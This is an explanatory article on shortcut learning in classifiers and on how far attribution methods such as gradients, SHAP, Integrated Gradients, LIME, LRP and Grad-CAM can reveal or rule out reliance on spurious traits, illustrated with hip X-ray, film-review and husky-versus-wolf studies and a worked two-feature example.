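# Can feature attributions rule out a model's reliance on spurious latent traits?

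## What is a spurious latent trait, and why do classifiers learn to rely on one?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a single input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image, the scores usually appear as a colored overlay, called an attribution map or saliency map; for a text, they appear as highlighted words. People who build or audit models use these explanations to check whether a model reaches its answers for a sensible reason, because a model can do well on standard tests while depending on something unrelated to its task, such as the scanner that made an X-ray. An explanation that highlights something irrelevant is a reason to worry, but it is much less clear whether an explanation that looks fine should be reassuring.

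Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input and return one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers build a classifier from examples whose labels they already know, called the training data, rather than writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

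Input features are the units that an explanation scores, such as pixels, image regions, words or the columns of a table. A latent trait is a property that a program must compute from many input features, such as the type of scanner, the age of the patient or the style of a writer. No single pixel shows the patient's age, and often no column in the dataset records it. Because a latent trait is spread across many features, it is also hard to delete. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a hiring tool at Amazon that favored men. Removing the applicants' names would not have fixed this bias, because the model could infer gender from other text, such as the names of women's colleges.

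### Correlation, encoding and reliance

Suppose that most patients with broken hips are X-rayed on one machine and most other patients on another. Scanner type then correlates with broken hips in the data, whether or not anyone trains a model. A model encodes the scanner type if someone can recover it from the numbers the model computes internally. A model relies on the scanner type if its output changes when the scanner type changes and the rest of the input stays the same. A model trained on this data might not encode the scanner type, or might encode it without relying on it. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a dataset artifact as a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task, and treats whether a given model exploits the artifact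 as a separate question.

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) examined correlation, encoding and reliance using a single collection of 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The dataset also included five patient variables (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, including the scanner and the priority of the order. Fifteen of these 19 variables were correlated with fracture across all the records, and the other four were correlated with it among X-rays from at least one scanner.

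To test encoding, the team ran the X-rays through a network already trained on everyday photographs and fitted simple models to its internal features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.79 for the order's priority and 0.78 for fracture. The scanner was the largest source of variation among the images.

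None of that shows what the fracture predictions depended on. To find out, the team built test sets in which the patients without a fracture increasingly resembled the patients with one, so that the accompanying variables no longer predicted a fracture.

| How the test set matched patients with and without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| No matching | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
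| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the fracture detector did no better than chance, which suggests that it had been predicting fractures from patients' traits and how the hospital had handled them. This evidence is indirect, though. Nobody altered an image to look as if it came from a different scanner and checked whether the output changed, and the result does not show which of the 19 variables the model relied on. The team had also shrunk each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased fine fracture lines. A detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail, scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients. So the task does not force a model to rely on such variables, although the Australian records had fewer variables to match, and those were more weakly associated with fracture.

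Even specialists confuse encoding with reliance. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) write in *ShortKit-ML* that scanner identity predicted fracture labels "with perfect accuracy" in the hip study, but the perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image. Their software tests whether a model's internal representation E carries information about an attribute A, such as a patient's sex, even when the label Y is known (I(E; A | Y) > 0 in information-theoretic notation). A positive result shows that the representation encodes the attribute, but a classifier built on it may or may not use that information.

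### Why "spurious" is a judgment about the task

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, arising by chance or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers by the reasons they gave for treating a correlation as spurious, and only 12 (4%) cited the lack of a causal link. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it is harmful (80, 28%), and that a human would not use it (53, 18%). A paper could count toward more than one reason.

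A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. This correlation is spurious by the causal definition, yet it is stable and useful for predicting the tides. The generalization standard requires specifying the conditions, because no correlation holds in every conceivable setting. Human-likeness can also be a poor standard, since a hospital may want a model precisely because it detects what radiologists overlook.

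A survey from researchers in Darmstadt, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines spurious correlations relative to a task. Once someone specifies which features are relevant to the task, any correlation between the label and another feature counts as spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. When the task is to classify the bird, the water behind it is spurious. Sorting by habitat instead would make the water relevant and the shape of the beak spurious, even though the images and their statistics would be the same.

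The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. A larger and better-balanced collection would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

For auditing a classifier, we can define a spurious trait as a latent trait or visible artifact that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a trait, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation changes. Whether a connection is valid depends on the task, so computation on the model alone can't show that a trait is spurious. An explanation method can at best reveal that a hip-fracture model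 relies on the patient's age, and someone who understands the task must then decide whether it should.

It is not obvious whether a model should use age, because older people do break their hips more often. Badgeley and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the hospital uses the model. A system that works entirely on its own may as well use everything it can infer from the image. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age, and who treats the model's score as independent evidence from the bones, will count age twice. The team simulated this mistake by combining the image model's output with the patient's records as though the two were independent. This reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both sources. The loss is small, but it comes from a trait that is medically related to hip fractures.

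### How training produces a shortcut

A shortcut needs no bug in the training procedure. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimization, looks for the model f with the smallest average error on the n training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The formula doesn't specify how f should get from inputs to labels. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the trained model will therefore prioritize a spurious attribute when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the real signal.

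Researchers only partly understand what makes a cue easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to how the network's architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimizer interact. Standard optimizers favor simple functions, and cross-entropy, the most common loss function, provides little signal for further learning once a simple predictor separates the classes. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to use the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Very large models are especially prone to relying on the shortcut because they can memorize the few training examples it gets wrong instead of learning the relevant features properly.

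To isolate the effect, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them perfectly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A person would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to other corners. The architecture played a part, because a convolutional network processes every region of an image in the same way and could not have learned the positional rule.

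Ordinary testing does not catch this because developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so a correlation in one also holds in the other. In the toy case, the network did well on new pictures as long as the stars and moons stayed in their usual corners. Similarly, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to understand human language, but careful examination showed that he was responding to subtle facial expressions in the people who questioned him. He could not answer when he could not see a face, but more tests with a visible questioner would not have revealed this. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans behavior" for similar cases in models, such as an image classifier that recognized horses by a photographer's watermark.

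Suppose a hospital has 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy carry a small metal tag that shows up in their X-rays. A rule that calls every tagged patient sick classifies 450 of the sick and 450 of the healthy correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. A rule that detects the disease itself, but imperfectly, gets 80%. Training that minimizes average error therefore favors the tag rule. If the developers hold out a random fifth of the patients for testing, the percentages there will be about the same, so the tag rule will still score higher.

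With these numbers, even a good model that uses both cues would follow the tag. Suppose the tag and the signs of disease err independently of each other. A tag multiplies the odds of sickness by 9 (90% against 10%), and visible signs of disease multiply them by 4 (80% against 20%). When the two conflict, the tag outweighs the signs by 9 to 4, so even the best possible combination gives the same verdict as the tag for every patient. The signs of disease affect only the model's confidence, which is about 97% when the cues agree and 69% when they conflict.

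Suppose the hospital sells its model to another hospital, where tags have nothing to do with illness. If a share t of patients there wears a tag, the tag rule correctly classifies 500 × t of the sick and 500 × (1 − t) of the healthy. That adds up to 500 correct out of 1,000, or 50%, whatever t is. The rule based on the disease still scores 80%.

Even at the first hospital, the tag rule misclassifies all 50 sick patients without a tag and all 50 healthy patients with one, but its overall accuracy of 90% hides these errors. Ye and colleagues recommend looking at the error in the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious attribute. That would expose the tag rule, but only if someone had recorded who wore a tag.

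The example is realistic. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scans, and it relied heavily on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### Film ratings and refried beans

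Some spurious traits are not latent. In a widely used dataset of IMDB film reviews, the labels come from the reviewers' own scores. A review is positive if its score is 7 or more out of 10 and negative if it is 4 or less (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Some reviewers also type the score into the text, so a model can learn to predict the label from "8/10" without using the rest of the review.

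Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, first reported that a classifier depended on these numbers. Their method searches for a small, fluent rewording that flips the classifier's answer, and they applied it to a classifier with 95.9% accuracy on test reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then measured the dependence in a model of their own, on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped the prediction in 9% of the reviews. Replacing it with 10 minus its value flipped 34%, and writing a 1 into positive reviews and a 10 into negative ones flipped 38%. These tests come close to the definition of reliance, since the researchers changed the trait and left the rest of the text alone. The model usually makes the same prediction without the rating, but a contradictory rating often changes it.

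An earlier experiment shows how precisely a model can learn such a cue. In *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019), a classifier received only the string "Rating x/10". Its predicted probability of a positive review was 0% for values of x up to 6, 38% at 6.5, and 100% from 7 upward. The jump falls just below the threshold the dataset's makers used to assign labels. The same paper found that only 0.7% of reviews end with such a rating. That is about 175 reviews in a test set of 25,000, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

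Whether the rating is spurious again depends on the task. The rating is excellent evidence of what the reviewer thought, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues call it an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not state the answer.

In a project led by Dartmouth Health, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, which no image of a knee could sensibly reveal. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. An AUC of 0.63 is weak, but it means the network ranks a bean avoider above a bean eater 63 times in 100, when chance would give 50. The network must have exploited some other property of the images that correlated with diet among these patients. Schilling describes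 such patterns as "easy to detect algorithmically but potentially misleading". The networks' saliency maps marked regions of the knee as important for the prediction about beans, and Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls these maps spurious.

An investigator can identify the spurious characters in the text of the film reviews, change them and count how many predictions flip, but the knee X-rays contain nothing comparable to point to.

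### Shortcuts that arrive with a pretrained model

Developers now usually build a classifier on top of a large model that someone else has trained on images without task labels, rather than training one from scratch. They fit a small classifier to the large model's internal representation of each input. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the classifier inherits shortcuts from this representation.

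For their medical case, they built a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays on the representation of PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the National Institutes of Health correctly, but its accuracy was 75.2% on the rest, which came from a more varied public collection. It wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free images from that collection, or about ten of 25. The researchers then applied an attribution method that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It traced the similarity between COVID-positive scans to text printed on both.

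That finding counts in favor of attribution, because it did not require a record of where the images came from. However, every COVID-positive training image came from the public collection and none from the National Institutes of Health, so almost any classifier would have learned from the labeled data alone to associate the public collection with COVID. The case therefore does not show that the representation caused the classifier to rely on image source.

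A test with photographs of trucks gives clearer evidence. A classifier built on CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP is derived, distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every image, its accuracy dropped to 80.5%. The accuracy of a network with the same architecture, conventionally trained on labels, fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP's early layers that responded most to text, the classifier's accuracy with the logo in place returned to 85.0%.

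The kind of shortcut depended on how the representation was trained. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained to match different crops of the same picture. The logo hardly affected them, but they were sensitive to people. On photographs of fish, many of which show an angler holding the catch, their representations responded mostly to the human rather than the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A person in the middle of a picture is an excellent cue for matching two crops, as lettering is for matching an image to its caption. Both cues were useful for the original training and became spurious only when the representation was used for a new task. A developer who inspects the labeled data for the new task may therefore find nothing wrong with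 it.

### Detecting a trait and ruling traits out

An attribution method that finds only one shortcut in five can still be useful to an investigator who suspects a model of relying on one, because a single confirmed shortcut is enough to show that the model has a problem. For example, the method might highlight a logo, and further tests might then confirm that the model's output depends on it.

Somebody who wants to approve a model for use has a different problem. A clean explanation supports approval only if a shortcut, had there been one, would probably have shown up. Call it a miss when an explanation fails to show real reliance, and a false alarm when it suggests reliance that does not exist. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that the model relies on some spurious trait, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. After a clean explanation the probability of reliance is

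p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If p = 30% and a = 10%, a clean explanation lowers the probability of reliance to about 2% when the miss rate is 5%, but only to 19% when the miss rate is 50%. When the miss rate is 90%, the probability stays at 30%, because clean explanations are then as common among models with a shortcut as among models without one.

The miss rate in this formula is an average over all the traits the model might plausibly rely on, and a method may do well on some and badly on others. Success in detecting reliance on logos does not show that a method will detect reliance on scanner types. In the hip-fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on age and sex, the two variables that most investigators would think of first and that public datasets most often include. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76. An auditor who stopped there would have passed the model.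 They found the dependence only because the hospital had also recorded symptoms, scanners and order priority.

Some spurious traits are not recorded anywhere. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each photograph of a product with photographs of intact ones. Pixel attribution maps put most of the weight on the actual defects and some on the background. But when the researchers changed the routine that shrinks the photographs to a better one that smooths out jagged edges, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been relying on very fine texture, which the old routine preserved and the new one removed. An auditor listing possible spurious traits, such as logos, lighting and camera type, would have had no reason to include the resizing routine, which is a setting in a software library.

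## How do attribution methods divide a decision among input features?

An auditor who uses an attribution method does not need a list of suspected traits, because the method also scores features nobody suspected. But the scores depend heavily on the method, and several popular methods give quite different impressions of the same decision even when the calculations are correct.

A model with two features is enough to show this. Let x₁ be 1 if an X-ray shows disease and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be 1 if it shows a hospital's metal tag. The model's output is

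f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂

where 1 means "sick" and 0 means "healthy". The output is 0 for a patient with neither feature and 1 for everyone else, so the tag alone is enough for a positive decision: f(0, 1) = 1. This model relies on the tag, because a healthy patient who puts one on goes from 0 to 1. The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, such as a faint tag, which some of the methods need. The patient whose diagnosis needs explaining has both the disease and the tag, so the input is (1, 1).

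### Small changes and single deletions

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps for photographs by computing the derivative of the network's score for one class with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. Each pixel's brightness on the map was the largest absolute derivative among its color channels. They reasoned that a pixel's weight in a linear model shows its importance, and that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model close to any one image.

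In the two-feature model, the gradient is 1 − x₂ for the disease and 1 − x₁ for the tag, so both are 0 at (1, 1). These zeros correctly describe small changes, since making the tag slightly fainter does not change the model's output while the disease is fully visible.

The same thing can happen with a single feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard network operation, replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output depends only on x. Researchers call this saturation.

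Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ gradient(x + noise)

They got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knew what the correct map was. In the two-feature model, the tag's gradient in each noisy copy is the negative of the noise added to x₁, so the average is again 0. Some versions average the absolute values instead, which gives each feature a score of about 0.12 with 15% noise. Doubling the noise would double the score.

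Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether the network recognized the object or used its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible.

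For the patient with both features, removing the tag changes the output by f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. Removing the disease changes it by f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0. Only removing both changes the output, because either feature alone keeps it at 1. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, encountered this problem when they tested explanations on simple models of product reviews, where they knew which words mattered to the models. A procedure that removed words one after another did badly on decision trees, because changing one word often didn't change the prediction.

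### Dividing the difference from a baseline

Integrated Gradients and SHAP avoid a row of zeros by comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs that stands for the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), a patient with neither disease nor tag. Both methods satisfy completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define as the requirement that the attributions φᵢ sum to the output minus the expected output on the baseline:

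Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

For our patient the scores must add up to 1 − 0 = 1, so at least one feature has to receive some credit.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a photograph with a black baseline, this means gradually brightening the whole picture from black and recording each pixel's gradient along the way. In the two-feature model, the points on the line are (α, α), where the gradient for each feature is 1 − α. The integral of 1 − α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so the disease and the tag each get 0.5. Most of the credit comes from the early part of the line, before the output levels off.

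Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. With 20 steps, each feature in our example gets 0.475, for a total of 0.95. With a single step, the method reduces to the gradient at the input multiplied by the input, and both scores are 0 again.

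SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. With d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that do not contain i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factor with the factorials comes from counting orders. One can get the same number by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much the expected output changes when feature i arrives.

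The disease and the tag can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature averages 0.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one-at-a-time occlusion uses only one term of this average, the one where the feature is added last. In our example, that term is 0 for both features.

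Both methods also satisfy linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues use a version that applies when a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Every feature then gets the score that its own function would give it. Sundararajan and colleagues state a broader version, in which the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. Linearity helps explain why the disease and the tag each score ½. The term x₁ adds 1 to the disease's score, and the term x₂ adds 1 to the tag's. Sarpong and Commey work out that the product x₁·x₂ gives ½ to each feature at this input, so subtracting it leaves each with ½. In a model without a product, such as 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, the gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would all return 0.7 and 0.3.

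Completeness and linearity make the scores add up, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they do not make a method reliable for predicting what the model would do if a feature changed. The two properties also do not determine how to split the credit. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

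### What the baseline hides

Changing the baseline changes the scores. If we compare our patient with one who has the disease but no tag, the baseline becomes (1, 0), where the output is already 1. The outputs don't differ, so both methods give both features a score of 0. The tag's score is correct because the tag added nothing to the output for someone who already had the disease.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for images and, for text, an all-zero vector in place of each word. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 for every black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, any method that multiplies by the pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Such a method would also fail to highlight a spurious black mark on a scan, however much the model depended on it.

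SHAP usually takes its baseline from a dataset. In the earlier hospital example, 450 of the 1,000 patients have both the disease and a tag, 50 have only the disease, 50 have only a tag, and 450 have neither. Our model's average output across these patients is 0.55, which leaves only 0.45 to divide, so each feature gets 0.225.

The user also has to decide how to fill in the unknown features when computing v(S). Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among inputs that share the known features, then treat the features as independent to simplify the calculation. The two versions can give different results. Suppose a better model outputs x₁ and ignores the tag. Its average output is 0.5 among all patients but 0.9 among tagged patients, because 90% of them are sick. The first version gives the tag ½ · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is a false alarm for an auditor because removing the tag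 would never change this model's output. The version that assumes independence gives the tag 0, but when features are strongly correlated, it has to run the model on combinations that rarely occur, where the outputs may mean little. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree about which version to use, and recommend that anyone publishing SHAP scores name the version they used.

### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

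LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, also switches features off, but in random combinations. It records the model's output for each combination and fits a linear model g to the results by minimizing

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is one combination and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input. The coefficients of g are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, the user limits how many features may have a coefficient other than 0.

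Our patient's two features have four combinations: both on, only the disease, only the tag, and neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting line gives the disease and the tag 0.5 each, the same as SHAP. If each removed feature cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, they get 0.2 each. As the neighborhood narrows further, the coefficients approach 0, the result of one-at-a-time occlusion. The attributions therefore depend on a setting that a reader of the explanation may never see. Sundararajan and colleagues make the related objection that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat part of the function.

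Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this regression return exactly the Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. It is useful because the number of subsets in the SHAP formula doubles with each added feature, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample of them.

### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works on the inside of a network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and call it relevance. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R(k) among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

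R(i←k) = R(k) · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. The process repeats for each layer until the relevance reaches the pixels, where positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but Bach and colleagues note that many different rules meet this condition, so LRP is a family of methods.

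The formula for f is not enough to compute LRP, which also needs a network. Two small networks match our model on all four yes-or-no inputs:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

For our patient, the two neurons in network A have activations 2 and 1, and the output subtracts the second from the first, so their relevances are 2 and −1. Each neuron splits its relevance evenly between the inputs, so the disease and the tag each receive 1 − ½ = ½. In network B, the only neuron is inactive and the whole output comes from the constant 1, so no relevance reaches the inputs and both score 0 (with the usual small term added to the denominator to prevent division by zero).

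Networks A and B give the same output for every pair of non-negative inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present a similar pair of networks, consider it a defect if a method gives different attributions for networks whose outputs are always the same. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP depend only on the function the network computes.

Grad-CAM computes attributions at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier instead of at the input pixels. This layer outputs many small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture a learned pattern appears. The method, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), averages the gradient of the class score over each grid and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to 0 and stretches the sum to the size of the picture. The grids in the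 paper's networks measured 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

The map is coarse, but it distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight different animals, whereas some of the earlier pixel-level methods produced nearly identical maps for both. Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, auditors cannot see an artifact that lowers a class's score on that class's map. Grad-CAM can also saturate. If one grid recorded the disease and another the tag, both weights would be 0 for our patient and the map would be blank.

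### Which patient the auditor explains

The scores also depend on the input. The table compares the patient who has both features with a healthy patient who wears a tag, using the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Disease and tag present | Only the tag present | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | disease 0, tag 0 | disease 0, tag 1 | Effect of a tiny change in one feature |
| One-at-a-time occlusion | disease 0, tag 0 | disease 0, tag 1 | Effect of removing one feature and keeping the other |
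| Integrated Gradients | disease 0.5, tag 0.5 | disease 0, tag 1 | Share of the output gained as all features grow together from the baseline |
| SHAP | disease 0.5, tag 0.5 | disease 0, tag 1 | Average effect of adding the feature, over all orders |
| LIME | between 0 and 0.5 each | disease 0, tag 1 | Slope of a straight-line fit to nearby deletions |

Every score in the second column is a correct measurement of what its method is defined to measure. The zeros from the gradient and occlusion are misleading only if someone reads them as "the model does not use the tag". Integrated Gradients and SHAP reveal the tag, but an auditor cannot tell from a score of 0.5 that the tag would have been enough by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how features interact.

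For the healthy patient with a tag, all five methods agree and the shortcut is obvious. But such patients are rare because the tag and the disease are strongly correlated in the data. Only 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have a tag and no disease, and they are the only ones for whom occlusion gives the tag a nonzero score. An auditor who picks ten patients at random has about a 60% chance of picking none of these 50.

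Ribeiro and colleagues compute explanations for many inputs, then select a few that together cover the features with the highest scores. This saves the auditor time but cannot reveal a feature that scored 0 in every explanation.

### The list of features limits the possible answers

All these methods start from a list of features and return one number for each. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the words in the document. For photographs, they use superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels that look alike, and gray them out to represent absence. They point out that these features cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the presence or absence of a patch does not describe the picture's tone.

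Single pixels would be a more neutral choice of feature, but removing one usually has a negligible effect. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports this problem for a classifier of galaxy images. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant one, often into arcs around it. The researchers therefore blacked out rings five pixels wide at various distances from the center. They could choose sensible features because they knew what a lens looks like, but someone who does not know what a shortcut looks like cannot choose features this way.

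Dividing an image into different features can change the scores even when the model and the image stay the same. Suppose the auditor divides the tag into nine patches and keeps the disease as one feature. If any one patch is enough for the model to recognize the tag, SHAP gives each of the ten features 0.1, so the tag's total rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model recognizes the tag only when all nine patches are present, the disease gets 0.9 and the tag's total falls to 0.1, or about 0.01 per patch. The two models make identical decisions on complete X-rays.

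If a hospital's records had a column for the tag, an explanation of a model trained on those records could include the tag by name. A model trained on the images takes only pixels as input, so an explanation can only mark pixel locations, and the viewer has to recognize that the marked pixels show a tag. Concept-based methods try to add such human-named properties to the list of features an explanation can include.

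### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can do this last step, in an experiment that became the standard example of finding a shortcut with attributions. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, they deliberately trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

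The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the superpixels behind each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

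| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The change is large, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the students were also much more certain about the snow the second time. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs and questions twice, since no comparison group did so without explanations. The students also saw no explanations of a sound classifier, so the experiment does not show how often they would have wrongly judged one to be flawed.

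The shortcut was also easy to find. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow from ten predictions alone, helped by two mistakes that both pointed to it. Snow fills whole superpixels and is easy to recognize in a highlighted patch.

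## Does zero attribution mean that the model ignores a feature?

SHAP can give a feature a score of 0 even when the model's output depends only on that feature. For example, suppose a model has one numerical input x and outputs f(x) = x², and the baseline is all numbers between −1 and 1, each equally likely. The average output over this baseline is 1/3. Completeness requires the SHAP scores to sum to the output minus this average, so the score for x is x² − 1/3. This score is 0 at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, although the slope of the output there, 2x, is about 1.15.

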